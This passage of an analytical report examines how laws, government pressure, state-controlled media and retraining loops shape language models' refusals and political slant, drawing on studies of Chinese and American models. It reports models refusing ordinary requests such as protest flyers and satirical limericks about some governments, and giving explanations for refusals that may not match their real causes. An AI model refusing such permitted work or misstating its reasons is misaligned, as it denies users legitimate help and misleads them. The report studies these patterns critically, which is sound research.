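Knowing exactly how developers respond to lost sales would not show how they respond to customers who want fewer refusals. A company that knows it lost subscribers to a cheaper rival has little reason to change its refusals. A company can respond to what departing customers wanted only if it finds out why they left, for example by asking them when they cancel. To measure this response, outsiders would need the customers' answers and a record of what managers did after reading them.

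## Laws and government pressure as a path from political preferences

Parents who can't get what they want as customers can turn to their legislators. A law against extreme dieting advice could change a chatbot even if nobody cancelled a subscription over the issue. For the parents' views to have this effect, legislators have to pass a law that reflects them, the developer has to comply, and its compliance has to change the answers that users see. Suppose a rise in parents' support raises the chance of a law from 10% to 30%. Suppose also that, if the law passes, there is a 60% chance that the developer will comply by retraining its model, which would add 10 percentage points to the refusal rate. The rise in support would then increase the expected refusal rate by 0.20 × 0.60 × 10 = 1.2 percentage points.

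Each link needs its own evidence, because a government that ignores its citizens can still make developers obey. Political scientists have studied the first link for decades, though on subjects other than AI. Much of the evidence on the other two comes from China.

### From preferences to law

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that average Americans have "little or no independent influence" on government policy. This was surprising because research such as "Dynamic Representation" had found that policy follows public opinion over time. Gilens had collected surveys about 1,779 policies proposed between 1981 and 2002. He estimated support for each policy at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles, and recorded whether the government adopted it within four years.

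Americans at different income levels mostly want the same things. Across the policies, support at the 90th income percentile has a correlation of 0.94 with support at the 50th and 0.84 with support at the 10th. If politicians listened only to the affluent, middle-income Americans would still get much of what they wanted, so policy would appear to respond to them when it didn't (spurious responsiveness). The political scientist Peter Enns argued that this overlap in preferences leaves middle-income Americans about as well represented as the affluent. Gilens replied that the overlap doesn't help them when the two groups disagree.

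To find out whom politicians follow, Gilens kept only the policies on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. He was left with 723 policies when comparing the 10th and 90th income percentiles. The coefficient linking support to adoption was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. The 2014 article instead included income groups and interest groups in one model of all the policies. Omar Bashir used simulated data to argue that this model could badly underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens. Gilens replied that the simulated data did not resemble the real data.

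Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that keeping only the disagreements creates *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that holds within each part of a dataset disappears or reverses when an analyst combines the parts. Suppose that Congress considers equal numbers of four kinds of policy:

| | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
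|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent like it more | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| The affluent like it more | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| The poor like it more | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| The poor like it more | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Among the policies that the affluent like more, those with 20 points more support from the poor have a 10-point higher chance of adoption. The same is true among the policies that the poor like more. But if an analyst combines all four rows, the average chance of adoption is 35% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour, so the poor appear to have no influence. This happens because the policies with the most support from the poor tend to be the ones they like more than the affluent do, and those pass less often.

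Enns tested whether this could explain Gilens's result. He simulated 1,000 datasets that resembled the real one but gave both income groups equal influence. As in the real data, policies that the affluent liked more had a higher chance of passing at any given level of support. Gilens's method gave a median coefficient of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as in the real data. When Enns accounted for which group liked each policy more, the coefficients in the real data became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. He says the same mistake led to findings that American policy is unrelated, or even opposed, to women's preferences.

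The corrected figures do not show that the poor have influence, either. When Enns simulated politicians who followed only the affluent, a similar correction still gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31. The table has the same ambiguity. If P is the percentage of the poor in favour and R the percentage of the affluent, each of these rules produces its last column exactly:

- Politicians follow both groups equally: 5 + 0.25P + 0.25R, plus 10 if the affluent like the policy more.
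- Politicians follow only the affluent: 10 + 0.5R.
- Politicians follow only the poor: 0.5P, plus 20 if the affluent like the policy more.

In Gilens's data, policies with more support from the public as a whole pass more often, even after adjusting for the positions of business lobbies and other interest groups. This association doesn't establish that public support causes policies to pass, since politicians and journalists may also influence public opinion. Enns concludes that the data cannot show which income group policy responds to.

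In a blog post, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires..."?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the article changes the political conclusion, given that policies still pass more often when the affluent like them more. Enns answered that this would be a different mechanism from responsiveness, and may not even be an advantage. In 1981, for example, 24% of the affluent and 12% of the poor supported supplying weapons to China, so a higher chance of passing would have gone against what most affluent people wanted.

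That answer is only partly convincing, because politicians who followed the affluent would also pass more of the policies that the affluent like more. But Enns's regressions show that some of the difference remains after adjusting for the affluent's level of support, so something else is probably involved, possibly the influence of the very rich. These data do not cover the very rich, because "affluent" here means the 90th percentile, where a family earned about $155,000 in 2022.

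A related problem affects the earlier comparison of parents and nurses, who disagreed on only 30 of 1,000 prompts. A model's responses to those 30 prompts can be misleading about which group it follows. If nurses usually want an answer and parents usually want a refusal, and the developer favours answering for its own reasons, the model will appear to follow the nurses.

### An order about the models that the US government buys

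A president can pressure developers without waiting for legislators. On 23 July 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

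The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to issue guidance. The guidance had to let vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing things like system prompts, specifications and evaluations. It also had to leave vendors room for different approaches, and make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. New contracts would have to include the two principles. If a vendor broke them and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency could end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

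A developer could respond to the order by retraining the model that everyone uses, or by supplying a separate version to the government, as Anthropic did for national security work. If it already considered its model truthful, it might comply fully by disclosing its system prompt and changing nothing else, so the order would have no effect on outputs.

The order also makes it hard to separate the effect of law from the effect of revenue. It says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market, and the main penalty for a vendor is losing the government as a customer. Any resulting change in a model would come through the law and then through revenue, so an analyst who reported separate effects for each would count the same change twice.

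To measure a change in outputs, a researcher would have to ask models from before and after the order the same political questions. The order does not define a test of neutrality, so the choice of questions could decide the result. Developers may also have had other reasons to change their models. One of the order's examples is a model that altered the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. A company would want to fix such a failure whether or not it sold to the government.

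Federal pressure may soon extend beyond procurement. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on companies that train models to "surreptitiously" distort factual answers for ideological reasons (Calvert, 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). The proposal doesn't bind anyone, but a cautious company might change its model in anticipation.

### Refusals by Chinese models

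China directly regulates what generative AI may say. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe rules that took effect on 15 August 2023. These require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid it from producing content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, audits how models answer sensitive questions. In 2025 it reported that one company had stopped using questionable data sources during an enforcement campaign, and that others had improved their blocking of political content. This is direct evidence that the law leads companies to comply, although the regulator has an interest in reporting success.

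In China the law mainly reflects what the government wants, so the preferences that reach the model through these rules are those of a small number of officials. The rules provide little evidence about the influence of ordinary citizens.

Pan and Xu looked for the effect on answers. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. Most models received each question in 100 separate conversations. Pan and Xu give these refusal rates for questions in Chinese:

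| Model | Origin | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36.5% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 31.7–32.0% |
| ChatGLM | China | 9.9% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | United States | 2.8% |
| GPT-4 | United States | 1.6–2.4% |
| Llama 2 | United States | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 0–0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 0% |

The ranges come from tests at different randomness settings. The models differed in accuracy as well as in how often they refused. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

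Besides regulation, gaps in training text could also explain the refusals. Decades of censorship have removed a lot of political information from the Chinese web, so a model trained on Chinese text might know too little to answer. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. If the gaps were the whole explanation, Chinese models should have answered far more questions in English than in Chinese. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

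A model that learns from Chinese examples to refuse questions about Tiananmen Square may also refuse them in English. Refusals in both languages on this test could therefore come from a developer's deliberate training or from habits the model picked up from Chinese text.

Chinese models might also refuse more questions of every kind, because their developers have less money and expertise or because their customers want something different. Pan and Xu tested this with 30 less sensitive questions from the set, about subjects such as Xi Jinping, Taiwan and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these than of the more sensitive questions, and the gap with the American models was much smaller. If the Chinese models were just more cautious or less capable, the gap would have been similar for both kinds of question.

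But Pan and Xu confirmed that these topics were less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information about them. Chinese developers could therefore find more training text about them. A shortage of text on the sensitive topics would produce the same pattern as deliberate censorship, so this comparison cannot distinguish the two. The English questions are more useful for telling them apart, because English text covers many of the topics that Chinese censors remove.

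The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested is based on a model released before the 2023 rules took effect, and it refused far less often than the other three. The rules may explain the difference, but ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which could explain it just as well. ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu do not use the comparison to identify the effect of the rules.

The researchers explicitly do not claim that regulation caused the refusals. The rules applied to all Chinese developers at once, so there was no unregulated Chinese company for comparison, and the study didn't compare any one developer's models before and after the rules. It shows that several rival explanations are insufficient on their own, but they could still account for part of the gap.

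### Where a service blocks an answer

A refusal from a Chinese chatbot may come from a filter that the company puts around the model rather than from the model itself. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied these filters in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They wrote 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, which made 240 queries, and sent each one five times to five services in March 2025. They decrypted the traffic between their browser and each company's server, which let them see information that the service never displayed.

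They found blocking at three stages. A service can reject the question before doing anything else, stop during or after a web search, or withdraw an answer that the model has already begun to write.

| Service | Queries blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 | Answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Answer (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | Question (74%) |
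| Doubao | 14 | Question (89%) |

In one case, Qwen's model was asked "Who is the leader of China?" and it named Xi Jinping and described his position. The server sent this answer to the browser, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. The law had changed the service but not the model's answer. A researcher who downloaded the same model and ran it without the filter would find no censorship of that question.

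Blocks on questions were very consistent, with four of the five services rejecting the same questions in all five attempts. Blocks on answers varied, because a model words its answer differently each time and only some versions trigger the filter. Of 349 queries that had an answer blocked at least once, only 29 had it blocked in every attempt. Someone who asked each question once would therefore miss some of the censorship.

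The study covers only visible blocking, so it leaves out refusals that developers train into the model. Pan and Xu measured refusals from the response text, which doesn't always show whether a model or a filter produced them. DeepSeek refused 36% of questions in their study and blocked 37% of queries in this one. These figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different questions and counted different kinds of refusal.

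The distinction between filters and training matters for estimating the last link. A company can add or remove a filter quickly, and could in principle apply it only to users in one country. Training affects everyone who uses the model, including companies abroad that build products on it. In this case, though, the filters also affected users abroad. Ablove and colleagues found the same consistent blocking of questions when they repeated their tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

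### Foreign laws and requests from Australia

American models may also reflect the laws of countries that have no legal power over the user. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (March 2026), which covers ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it asked the models in English to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. It made each request five times from an internet address in Australia, through servers mainly in the United States.

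The models refused 34% of the requests about restrictive places and 14% of those about permissive ones. The Board counted a limerick without any criticism as a refusal. DeepSeek's two models could not plausibly have produced the gap alone, because if each model received the same number of requests, they would have had to refuse every request about restrictive places and none about permissive ones. The Board also names models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among those less willing to criticise repressive governments.

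Thai law could influence how an American company's model answers an Australian's request for a limerick about the Thai king in several ways, even though it does not require the company to refuse. Text from countries that punish criticism contains less criticism, so models have fewer examples to learn from. Developers tell their users not to break local laws, and training a model to avoid helping with illegal acts could make it treat writing a Thai protest flyer as illegal. Companies may also worry about losing access to a market. According to Fortune (2026), the Board suggested that models had absorbed biases from their training data and that companies might have weighed risks and liabilities.

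Raters might also be trying to protect the user. A rater who knows that protesters in Saudi Arabia risk prison might mark down an answer that helps someone join a protest there. The law would then have changed the model by making protest dangerous, even if nobody at the company wanted to please the Saudi government. When the Board asked for opinions, models were more likely to discourage protest against restrictive governments, and they often cited legal risk or safety rather than approval of the government.

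However, a model's explanation is poor evidence of why it refused. Gemini 3 Pro said it could not produce content that violated Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which ban insults to the monarchy. In other refusals, models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models wrote flyers criticising Donald Trump and King Charles. The Board warns that such explanations may have nothing to do with what actually happened.

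The Board does not claim to know the cause of the gap, though Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the "clear implication" is that the models somehow reflect the restrictions of repressive regimes. That is plausible, but the restrictive places differ from the others in more than their speech laws. For example, their protests may be more violent, and English-language satire of their leaders may be rarer. The Board found no significant difference in how often models refused to give opinions about the two sets of governments, which is some evidence against a general reluctance to discuss the restrictive ones.

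The Australian address also proves less than it seems to, because nothing in the Board's prompts indicated to the models that the user was outside the reach of the restrictive laws. The flyer request began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume that the user was there. A better test would be to request one flyer for a protest in Bangkok and another for a protest outside the Thai embassy in Canberra. If models refused the first much more often, the danger to protesters would be a likely reason. If they refused both equally often, they would more likely have learned to avoid criticising the Thai king wherever the user was.

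## Public text and state media as a path through training data

A government can also influence a model whose developer is not subject to its laws. The government shapes what newspapers publish, other websites copy the text, and the developer trains a model on the copies along with the rest of the web. If this makes the model's answers more favourable to the government, the government has influenced them without contacting the developer, and quite possibly without meaning to. Parents who publish articles about dieting can influence models in the same way, but a state has far more control over what other people publish.

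*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines this path in six studies, five on China and one comparing 37 countries. The researchers mostly test models from American companies, which Chinese censorship law does not govern. They use two collections of what they call *state-coordinated media*. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and the other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

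### From government scripts to training data

To see whether this text reaches training data, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open dataset built from web crawls, which has about 189 million documents in Chinese. They counted a document as a match if its five-word sequences overlapped enough with those of a state-coordinated article. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the cut-off; one judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other 95%. In total, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. Among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

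Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who excluded every such site on the researchers' list would still collect most of this text. The sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Most of the documents shared passages with a state-coordinated article, often in standard official language, but did not reprint it in full.

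Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) states that scripted news appears in training data 41 times as often as Chinese Wikipedia. That figure compares documents that share text with state media to documents with a Wikipedia web address. When the researchers used text matching for both, the ratio was about 12.

These figures show that the text is present, but they do not measure the effect of state control on the training data. To measure that, we would need to know what CulturaX would contain if the state had left the media alone. Newspapers would still have covered many of the same events, sometimes favourably. But censors also remove critical articles, and a count of matches can't detect their absence. The share of state text also depends on other publishers. State media rarely charge readers, while newspapers such as the *New York Times* are suing to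 keep their articles out of training data. If 24 of every 100 documents on a topic contain state text and other publishers withdraw 20 of the remaining 76, the state's share rises to 30% even if the state publishes nothing new.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorised phrases from state-coordinated media. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of that media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and counted how often each model produced a near-copy of the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. The state phrases were not easier to guess, since only 6% of them had a single observed ending in a sample of CulturaX, compared with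 44% of the other phrases.

If a model can complete a phrase, the phrase was almost certainly in its training data, but not necessarily in an article from a state newspaper. A foreign journalist who quotes a slogan to criticise it also adds it to the web. However, some models could continue longer passages from scripted articles, which are less likely to come from a quotation. The percentages do not estimate how much state media the models have memorised, because the researchers chose the phrases that a model would be most likely to remember.

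### Training one model on different Chinese text

The next link runs from training text to answers. Unlike Ceron and colleagues, who only compared the two, Waight and colleagues changed the text. They took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its training separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news;
- other news from state-controlled newspapers, which they matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length;
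- documents from CulturaX of similar length, after removing any that resembled state-coordinated text.

They then gave every version the same training in following instructions, mostly in English, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a version without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would judge the answer more favourable about half the time. After 6,400 examples of scripted news, it did so almost 80% of the time.

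This result would be hard to interpret without the other two sets, because training on any Chinese text might make the model more favourable. People in China may think better of their government than English speakers do, or the model may become more favourable as its Chinese improves. The CulturaX set shows how much ordinary Chinese web text shifts the answers. The unscripted news set shows the effect of training on articles about similar subjects that the government did not script, from newspapers it controls. All three sets made the answers more favourable, and scripted news did so the most. For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on CulturaX answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no but described a hybrid system, and the version trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

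The comparison between scripted and unscripted news isolates the effect of the scripts fairly well, but the matching may be imperfect because a topic such as "local politics" is broad enough for the scripted articles to cover more flattering events. The comparison underestimates the total effect of state control, because the state also controls the newspapers in the unscripted set. A country with a free press would produce different articles, and none of the three sets represents them.

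The 80% also measures only how often the answers became more favourable, so a model that became very slightly more favourable on every question would score 100%. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect. They got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

Commercial training differs from this experiment in ways that could make the effect smaller. The model was trained on the state's articles last, and later text tends to have more influence than earlier text. The articles also came in an unbroken series, whereas in a commercial dataset they would be scattered among billions of other documents. When the researchers translated the instruction training data into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news shrank, which suggests that a developer's later training can remove some of that effect.

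### Asking in Chinese and in English

Outsiders can't retrain GPT-4o on a version of the web without Chinese state media, so Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English. They reasoned that a model answering in Chinese draws more heavily on Chinese text. The Llama experiment supports this, since scripted news changed answers in Chinese and Japanese, which share characters, more than it changed answers in English.

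Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing the language of the prompts. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, so prompting in Chinese does not make the model's answers more favourable to governments in general. With another model as the judge and a similar set of questions, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese.

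The researchers then repeated the comparison with questions real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese, so the researchers' wording did not create the pattern.

But changing the language of a prompt changes more than the influence of state media. Prompting in Chinese also makes the model draw more on everything else written in Chinese, including the sincere opinions of patriotic citizens. The developer may have used different raters or examples for Chinese. The model may also tailor its answers to a presumed Chinese reader, much as Kearney and colleagues found that markers of identity in a user's writing changed the answers. And if English-language writing about China is unusually critical, that could explain part of the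 gap.

The comparison can also miss real influence. Suppose state media makes favourable answers 15 percentage points more common in Chinese and 5 points more common in English. The gap between the languages is then 10 points, although the state has influenced both. A company could remove the gap by translating every question into English before the model answers it. State media would still make favourable answers 5 points more common, but the comparison would no longer detect it.

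### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state media has this effect in China, it should have a similar effect in other countries where the government controls the press. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so that one government could plausibly dominate the text in that language. They asked four models about each country's institutions, leaders and political system, in the national language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed little difference between the languages, and the GPT models tended to be more critical in the national language.

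This is the only one of the six studies that compares places with more and less state control, so it comes closest to testing the whole path. But the researchers could not assign press freedom at random, and it correlates with many other differences between countries. For instance, Turkmen has far less text online than Swedish, so a model's training data may contain little criticism of Turkmenistan's government in Turkmen for reasons besides censorship. Also, only six of the 37 countries fall into the lowest category of press freedom.

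The researchers tested other explanations for the pattern. When they asked models about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, the pattern mostly disappeared, so it does not come from models being more polite in certain languages. The pattern also held for most models when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the language of comparison, so a slant in English text is unlikely to explain it.

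### The same tests on newer models

The models in these studies were old by the time the paper came out. Messing, one of its authors, reports that the team repeated the phrase test and the comparisons between Chinese and English and between countries on then-current models. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89, which for 38 countries gives a 95% interval of about −0.94 to −0.80. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5. Every newer model in the Chinese and English comparison was again more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

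The newer models also completed far more of the state's phrases. Messing attributes this to their size, since larger models memorise more. But the old and new rates are not directly comparable. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the team's website, explains that the researchers allowed the newer models longer responses and gave them different instructions.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, strongly favoured China in both Chinese and English, and sometimes used official slogans in its English answers. Chinese law and training text could both have contributed to this, and comparing the model's Chinese and English answers would show little of either influence.

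These repeats show that the patterns have lasted through several generations of models. They do not include the training experiment, so they add no new evidence that state text causes the patterns.

### Why the links do not add up to a total

It is tempting to chain the results together. State control puts text into the training data, and text of that kind makes answers more favourable, so state control must make answers more favourable. This doesn't follow, even if both links are real. Suppose that a model's answers depend as follows on how many of every 1,000 Chinese documents in its training data contain official phrases:

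| Documents with official phrases, per 1,000 | Answers favourable to the government |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 60% |

Without government scripts, newspapers would still repeat official language in 10 documents per 1,000. The scripts raise this to 20. A researcher who studies the training data will correctly find that scripting doubles the amount of official text. Another, who starts with a model that has seen none of this text and adds 10 documents per 1,000, will correctly find that favourable answers rise by 20 points. Yet the scripts have no effect on the answers, which are 60% favourable with or without them. The experiment doesn't measure the scripts' effect because it raises the amount of official text from 0 to 10 documents per 1,000, whereas the scripts raise it from 10 to 20.

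Something like this could happen in practice. Llama 2's training data contained almost no Chinese state media, so the experiment measured the effect of adding the first few thousand articles. Commercial models have probably been trained on a great many already, so one more article may make no difference.

The chain can also break when its links are measured on different models. One company might keep the state's text but train the slant away afterwards. Another might filter the text out, although including it would easily have changed its model's answers. Scripting would then change the first company's training data but neither company's answers. Multiplying the shares at each link, as in the earlier pass-through calculation, works only if every link describes the same model and the same change.

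Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media is the single explanation that best fits all six. For example, people in China and other countries without a free press might write more favourably about their governments because they sincerely approve of them. That would explain the differences between languages and between countries, but not why scripted news affected Llama more than other news on similar topics, which would need a separate explanation.

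This is a good argument that the path exists, but it gives little evidence of how strong the path is. All six studies could have found much the same results if state media caused a tenth of the gap between Chinese and English answers and sincere opinion caused the rest.

Even an exact figure for the effect of state text would not show how much a model responds when officials' preferences change. The scripted articles date from 2012 to 2022, and old articles stay online. If the government reversed its message and kept publishing at the same rate, the new articles would make up only 8% of the scripted text after a year. A model could therefore reflect what officials wanted over the past decade and barely respond when they change their minds.

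### Which other groups could use this path

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a lot, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. They tested the last condition, that the language is spoken mainly in one country, on official childhood vaccine schedules from 59 countries. Models often gave the American schedule regardless of the question's language. But when a country's schedule differed from the American one, models were more likely to give the local recommendation if few people outside the country spoke its language.

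By these standards, parents who write in English about extreme dieting are badly placed to change a chatbot's answers, because they word their views in thousands of different ways and English has the most competing text. Iceland's health ministry could probably change a chatbot's answers in Icelandic more by publishing one standard warning and getting every school and clinic to copy it.

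## Loops in which model outputs shape later training

A warning about dieting that Iceland's health ministry publishes can enter training data more than once. One model learns it from the ministry's website and repeats it to users. Some users paste the answer into blog posts and school newsletters, and the next model learns from those too. The chatbot may also change what Icelanders think about dieting, and the people who rate its answers may get used to seeing a warning. This report has so far treated opinions, labels and public text only as causes of a model's outputs, but in such a loop they are also partly effects of them.

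### Why the variables need dates

The mediation formula no longer works if a graph has arrows both from labels to refusals and from refusals back to labels. The formula takes the labels first and then the refusals given those labels, but a cycle has no such order.

Causes precede effects, so two variables can form a cycle only if at least one of them covers several points in time (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025, *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs*). Aspirin relieves headaches and headaches lead people to take aspirin, but an aspirin at noon cannot affect a headache at eleven. "This year's labels" and "this year's refusal rate" each cover twelve months, so they can form a cycle. January's labels can affect the model released in March, and that model's refusals can affect the labels that raters give in June.

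Analysts *unroll* a loop by splitting each of its variables into dated versions, so that no arrow in the causal diagram points backwards in time. Group preferences affect the first training signal, which affects the first model's outputs. Those outputs and the group's preferences both affect the second training signal, which affects the second model's outputs, and so on. If outputs also change the group's preferences, analysts date those as well.

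Unrolling the loop also reveals a confounder. The first model's outputs affect the second round of labels, and they also directly affect the second model's outputs if the developer builds the second model on top of the first. An analyst estimating the effect of the later labels therefore has to account for the first model's outputs, which the group's preferences have already changed.

### One shift followed through several rounds

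Suppose a group's average preference, on a scale from 0 to 1, shifts by 0.10 and stays there. Half of each training signal reflects the group, and the other half echoes the current model. Pass-through from the signal to the next model's outputs is 0.6. If Yₜ is the change in the outputs of model t caused by the shift, then

Yₜ = 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × Yₜ₋₁) = 0.030 + 0.3Yₜ₋₁.

| Round | Change in signal from the group | Change in signal from the echo | Change in outputs |
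|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| Limit | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.043 |

Each round adds 0.3 times what the previous round added, so the total approaches 0.030 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.043. A study that stopped after one round would measure 70% of the long-run effect. In general, the fraction measured after one round is 1 minus the product of the echo's share of the signal and the pass-through. If only a quarter of the signal echoed the model, that fraction would be 85%.

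The echo reduces the group's influence here because model-written material replaces half of the group's data. Without the echo, the whole signal would reflect the group, and outputs would change by 0.060 in the first round. With it, the effect grows each round but stays below 0.060. If the developer kept all of the group's data and added the echo to it, the effect would start at 0.060 and rise to 0.086.

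Model outputs can also change the group's opinions, which then affect later training. If the group's preference rises by a further 0.2 for every unit by which outputs change, the 0.3 in the equation becomes 0.36. The limit is then 0.047, and a one-round study measures 64% of it. The loop also means that preferences continue to affect outputs after people abandon them. If the group returned to its old view after the first round, the second model's outputs would still be 0.009 higher than if the group's view had never shifted.

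### When measurements are coarser than the feedback

An analyst who knows the size of the shift and observes the first two models can work out the pass-through and the echo's share of the signal. The first round's effect is 0.3 times the shift, so the pass-through times the group's share is 0.3. The second round adds 0.3 times as much as the first, so the pass-through times the echo's share is also 0.3. The two shares add up to 1, so the pass-through is the sum of these two products, 0.6, and the echo is half of the signal.

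Someone who observed only the third model would see a change of 0.042, which is equally consistent with the true explanation and with a pass-through of 0.42 and no echo. The difference would matter to a developer that planned to replace model-written data with the group's own, because its next model would change by 0.060 under the true explanation but by only 0.042 under the other.

Reisach and colleagues note that unrolling a loop requires measurements at a finer time scale than the original variables had. Such measurements often don't exist. Cursor can release a retrained coding agent every five hours, so a weekly survey of programmers could miss more than 30 rounds of retraining between waves.

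Coarse data can also mislead about the direction of influence. *Granger Causality in Extremes* (2024) describes two variables that affect each other with a delay of one second. Recording them in two-second blocks makes the effects look simultaneous, and they may look strong in both directions. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) recounts a 1976 result that averaging over time can make a one-way influence look mutual. Yearly averages of parents' opinions and of refusals could therefore suggest that the model had changed the parents when only the parents had changed the model. More years of the same data would not necessarily help, because slow sampling can leave several causal structures that fit all the observations (*One Thing Leads to Another*, 2026).

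### Effects of a sequence of treatments

Where dated measurements exist, direct and indirect effects can be defined as the results of two successive interventions. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2012) uses a first intervention to set the treatment and a second to draw the mediator from a distribution that does not depend on the treatment. The difference in the outcome between treatments is the *standardised direct effect*. A developer could measure it by letting a campaign run in some markets, releasing a first model, and then training every market's second model on labels drawn at random from the same archive.

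Let x be the campaign's status, v the first model's refusal rate, z the later labels and Y the second model's refusal rate. If P*(z) is how common each level of the labels is in the archive, the average of Y is

Σ E[Y | x, v, z] × P(v | x) × P\*(z),

summed over v and z. The first model responds to the campaign as it normally would, and only the labels stay fixed. To estimate this from existing records, an analyst needs all four variables in many markets. The first model's refusals may confound the later labels and outputs, even though the campaign changed them, as long as the analyst has measured them and no other common cause remains hidden.

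The natural direct effect is the special case in which the labels come from the distribution they would have had without the campaign. If v affects both the labels and the outcome, v is a recanting witness, and Didelez and colleagues regard the effect as undefined. They advise choosing effects that somebody could produce. A placebo isolates a drug's chemical effect by giving treated and untreated patients the same expectations, but patients can work out which pill they got if the drug has a noticeable side effect. Shielding raters from a campaign could fail in the same way if they used the first model at home and saw that it refused more.

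VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) extend interventional effects to any number of rounds in *Mediation Analysis with Time-Varying Exposures and Mediators*. For two rounds, let m₁ and m₂ be the labels and l the first model's outputs. Their *mediational g-formula* gives the average final outcome if the campaign's status is a but the labels follow the pattern they would have under status b:

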